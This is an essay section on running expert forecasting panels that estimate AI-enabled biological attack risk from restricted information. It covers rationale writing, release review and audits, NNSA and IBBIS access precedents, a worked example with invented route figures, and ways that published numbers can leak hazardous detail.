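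Members read the files in a room that no copies or notes may leave, and enter their answers on a computer without a network connection. Each member gives a private estimate before reading the restricted detail, another after reading it, and a third after the discussion. The IDEA protocol already collects the last two. The first takes a few minutes per question and shows roughly how much the detail changed each member's estimate.

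During the discussion, the facilitator should let members debate whether an obstacle would stop an attacker, but interrupt if they start working out how to get past it.

Every member then writes two rationales. The full one names the obstacle and cites the evidence, and is not shared outside the panel. The public one might read: "Most attempts fail at a stage that takes practice. AI makes planning quicker but does little for that stage. A trial in which beginners mastered it within a month would change my mind." This names no technique, but readers can see what the estimate depends on and which result would overturn it. Writing the public version from scratch is safer than deleting words from the full one, because readers can often infer the missing words from what remains. A second member should confirm that the public version gives the real reasons for the estimate.

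### Release and audit

The person who approves publication should have taken no part in the study and have no stake in its conclusions. The reviewer checks the text and numbers, both in isolation and together with anything the organisers have already published. The organisers should also set a deadline for the review and a date for reconsidering whatever the reviewer held back. The Frontier Model Forum suggests companies might share a model's specific weaknesses more widely once they have fixed them or after a preset time, such as 12 months.

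A cleared outsider then audits the record. If the organisers publish the auditor's questions before the study begins, readers will know what the audit covered. The auditor might have to say whether every member read the same files, whether the public rationales match the full ones, whether the calculations are right, and whether the release reviewer blocked anything only because it was embarrassing. Yes-or-no answers would disclose nothing about an attack.

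### Precedents for controlled access

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the work began with Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic believed it was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. NNSA staff questioned the models in a secure setting so that the agency could test them without sharing its secrets with Anthropic.

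Anthropic later needed some of that knowledge to build a classifier, a program that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial conversations, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. This way, the agency did not have to reveal classified information or the company its users' conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the result that August.

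The list of warning signs is the nearest precedent for a public rationale, because people with secret knowledge wrote down a usable part of it for people without clearance. The checking of artificial conversations resembles an audit, and an audit would share its limits. Real conversations were more complicated than the artificial ones, and the classifier wrongly flagged some that were only about Middle East news. An auditor who checks a panel's method with invented numbers could likewise miss problems that arise only with the real ones. The NNSA also checked labels with known answers, which is easier than checking probabilities.

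A biosecurity paper that appeared in *Science* in October 2025 provides a precedent outside government. The researchers wanted other scientists to be able to repeat their work, but some of the data and code could have helped an attacker. In the discussions they held about what to release, some people wanted everything published and others urged restraint. The researchers gave the hazardous material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, which controls access under rules that Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* sets out:

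- Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
- A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant and the research are legitimate.
- The material is in several tiers according to hazard, from low-risk summaries to critical software.
- Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it, before they receive anything.
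- IBBIS can lift restrictions when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

An endowment from the researchers pays for storage and for running the scheme. A forecasting study needs similar arrangements, because nobody can score a forecast for 2035 unless someone still holds the record then. The closed room is stricter than the IBBIS scheme in one respect, because IBBIS sends material to approved applicants and then has to rely largely on their promises. The scheme's rules are public, but Microsoft gives no figures for approvals or refusals, so outsiders can't judge the rules' effect.

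Organisers could also draw vetting criteria from *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The framework recommends tiers of access according to risk, criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user, and ways of verifying users. It is a proposal, and a month after publishing it, NTI still planned to define the tiers and build a platform showing how such access could work.

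### A worked example

Suppose an attacker could use one of three routes. The vetted panel knows what they are, and everyone else knows them, at most, as A, B and C. All the figures here are invented:

| Route | Chance that an attacker chooses it | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| B | 30% | 2% | 6% |
| C | 20% | 4.5% | 16% |

The panel weights each success rate by the chance that an attacker chooses the route:

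without AI: 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 4.5% = 2%

with AI: 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 16% = 6%

It releases only these two averages. The open panel estimates 0.2 attempts a year, or one every five years, and a 25% chance that a successful attack causes large-scale harm. The organisers multiply:

without AI: 0.2 × 2% × 25% = 0.1% a year

with AI: 0.2 × 6% × 25% = 0.3% a year

Strictly, these are expected numbers of harmful attacks, but at such low rates they are almost the same as probabilities.

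The organisers should ask the vetted panel about several assumptions behind the simple arithmetic. One is that AI does not change which route attackers choose. Route C gains most from AI, so more attackers should choose it when they have AI. If the chances of choosing routes A, B and C became 30%, 30% and 40%, average success with AI would be 8.8% and the annual risk 0.44%. The panel should therefore estimate the chances of choosing each route separately with and without AI.

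Another assumption is that an attacker who fails on one route gives up. Anterola and colleagues point out that attackers can complete some stages of a biological attack in more than one way, and that a model with a single small probability for such a stage understates the risk. If every attacker in the example could try all three routes, and failure on one did not affect the others, the chance of at least one success with AI would be:

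1 − 0.98 × 0.94 × 0.84 ≈ 23%

That is almost four times the average of 6%. Few attackers would have the time and money to try everything, so the true figure is probably between the two.

The last assumption is harder to handle because it involves both panels. The open panel gave one figure for harm, but some routes may do more harm than others. Suppose the chance of large-scale harm after success is 10% for A, 20% for B and 70% for C. Weighted by how often attackers choose each route, these average 25%. But with AI, more than half of the *successful* attacks use route C, so the average over successful attacks is 45%, and the annual risk is 0.54% instead of 0.3%. The open panel could not have known this, and no one asked the vetted panel about harm.

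Organisers can avoid the mistake without moving the whole question to the vetted panel. The open panel could estimate harm for several broad types of attack, described in publishable terms. A cleared organiser would then match each route to a type, do the multiplication in private and release the total.

### What the published numbers reveal

The vetted panel in the example chose to release the 6%. If it had wanted to keep that figure back, publishing the total along with the open panel's two factors would have given it away:

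0.3% ÷ (0.2 × 25%) = 6%

The figures for each route are more dangerous to publish because they would show which routes succeed most often. With AI, C succeeds eight times as often as A, yet half of all attackers choose A. If the figures made every attacker switch to C, average success would rise from 6% to 16% and the annual risk from 0.3% to 0.8%. In this example, AI added 0.2 percentage points to the risk, and publication would add another 0.5. Calling the routes A, B and C offers some protection only while nobody can guess from the rationales which is which.

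Route figures can also leak indirectly. Suppose the organisers publish a second average a year later for attackers who use only A and B. It would be 3.5%. Anyone who also knew that C accounted for 20% of choices could work out its success rate:

(6% − 0.8 × 3.5%) ÷ 0.2 = 16%

A chart can have the same effect. If the organisers run a simulation that picks a route at random each time and publish a chart of the success rates it used, the rates will cluster around 2%, 6% and 16%. The size of each cluster will show how often attackers choose that route.

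The organisers can limit leaks by pooling figures, rounding them to bands or withholding a factor. Each makes the result less useful:

| What the organisers publish | What a reader can work out | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Success averaged over all routes, with the other factors | Average success of 2% and 6% | Which route a safeguard should block |
| Success in bands of 1–3% and 3–10%, with the other factors | Annual risk of 0.05–0.15% and 0.15–0.5% | Whether AI raised the risk a lot or hardly at all |
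| The totals and the number of attempts, without the chance of harm | Success × harm, and the threefold increase | The means to try a different figure for harm |

Pooling works best when no route dominates the average and no reader knows most of the figures used to calculate it. An attacker who already had good estimates for routes A and B, and for how often people choose each route, could calculate the figure for route C from the average. Averaging over more routes makes this harder, but it also makes the average less informative for a company deciding which capability to restrict.

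Bands protect the success rate only if the organisers also round the total, and one significant figure is still too precise. A reader who sees 0.3% knows that the total is between 0.25% and 0.35%, so the success rate must be between 5% and 7%. Bands can also mislead. A rise from 2.9% to 3.1% crosses a boundary and looks important, while a rise from 3.1% to 9.9% does not show. Readers may also mistake the band for the panel's uncertainty, when it reflects only how much the organisers were willing to reveal, so the organisers should state the uncertainty separately.

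Withholding a factor hides less than it seems to. The totals are still 0.1% and 0.3%, so anyone who assumes that AI leaves the other factors unchanged can infer that AI tripled the attackers' chance of success. Readers may also be able to estimate the missing factor from other studies. Righetti put the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic at between 10% and 40%. Using that range for the missing factor would put the chance of success with AI between about 4% and 15%. Withholding the factor also prevents honest critics from replacing a factor they disagree with and recalculating the result.

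Pooling is usually the best choice, since an average over several unnamed routes gives an attacker little to act on. Bands make more sense when there are only one or two routes, because the average is then almost a route-level figure. Withholding a factor should be the last resort. The organisers can test whichever method they choose by asking someone who has seen only the public documents, including all earlier ones, to reconstruct the missing numbers.

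The people who must act on the study may need more detail than the public does. A developer cannot block route C without knowing that it is the problem, so the release reviewer could approve another, more detailed version for named officials and company staff. Some channels for this already exist. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes an information-sharing agreement and the Forum's plans to share tools and resources that are too sensitive to publish.

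### Choosing the vetted panel

Anterola and colleagues argue that a vetted panel on a biological subject should include more than biologists. Biosecurity experts can judge what a model's test scores mean for real work, but specialists in biological weapons are better placed to say whether a scenario is realistic, and people who work in biodefence know how well each barrier is likely to hold.

In the worked example, laboratory scientists could estimate the success rates of 2%, 6% and 16%, but they may know little about which route an attacker would choose. If they treated all three routes as equally likely, they would put average success with AI at 8% instead of 6%. A weapons specialist might know that groups tend to prefer familiar methods to effective ones. A biodefence specialist might know that the authorities usually notice one kind of preparation early, which would lower a success rate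 that seemed reasonable from laboratory work alone.

A panel of seven could have two laboratory scientists, two weapons specialists, two people from biodefence and one person who tests AI models. With at most two experts in each field, one mistaken member can account for half of the panel's expertise on a subject. Anterola and colleagues include small panels and restricted access among the obstacles to a standard method for biological risk. They report that no published elicitation has yet estimated every stage of a biological attack separately, with an explicit baseline, in a form that different companies accept. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act, with SaferAI responsible for the risk modelling.

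People who pass the same security checks have often worked for the same agencies and read the same reports, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the errors of six experts have an average correlation of 0.5, their average is only as reliable as that of 1.7 independent experts. Suppose the organisers instead recruit three of the six from a different community, and the correlation stays at 0.5 within each half but falls to 0.2 between the halves. The average is then as reliable as that of about 2.3 independent experts, which is still a small number, but the improvement requires no extra access to restricted detail.

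Full government clearance makes such recruitment difficult, because it usually excludes foreigners and puts off academics who want to publish freely. If the restricted detail is hazardous but not classified, organisers could use checks closer to those of IBBIS, which are based on identity, employer and purpose. These checks would admit a wider range of opinion but would probably protect less well against a determined spy. Organisers could use them for most files and require full clearance only for the few that need it.

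The organisers can also divide the vetted panel into two groups, as SaferAI did in its pilot, and keep them apart until both have given their final answers. A panel of six would form groups of only three, so one person could easily lead a group to a wrong answer. But if the groups agreed, it would be harder to attribute the agreement to one persuasive member.

### Checking a panel that outsiders cannot see

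Both panels should answer the same harmless seed questions, and the organisers should publish the scores. If the vetted panel's intervals are too narrow on these questions, its interval for the restricted factor is probably too narrow as well. Good scores would be less conclusive evidence that the restricted interval is wide enough.

The open panel should also make its own estimate of the restricted factor, using only publishable material, before its members learn the vetted panel's estimate. If it puts the probability of success with AI at 3%, the annual risk would be 0.15%, half the figure based on the vetted panel's 6%.

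The estimates that vetted members made before reading the restricted files help explain the gap between the panels. If these members also began at about 3% and moved to 6% after reading, the files probably caused the change, and the auditor can check whether they justify it. If the members began at 6%, the files added little and the disagreement comes from the members' backgrounds. The organisers could then let the two panels debate it using publishable material. They would also know that fewer people need to read such files next time.

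Publishing both estimates can reveal hazardous information. If the open panel estimates 1% and the vetted panel, which has read the secret files, estimates 6%, an attacker learns that the task is easier than the public evidence suggests and may look for the reason. The release reviewer therefore has to consider whether the gap itself is hazardous. If it is, the organisers can give both estimates to the decision-maker and the auditor, and publish only a combined total in a broad band.

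Publishing the vetted experts' names would let critics look for conflicts of interest, but it would also give spies and hackers a list of people who have read the files. The organisers could instead publish the members' fields and types of employer, and have the auditor confirm that nobody on the panel works for the developer whose model is under review.
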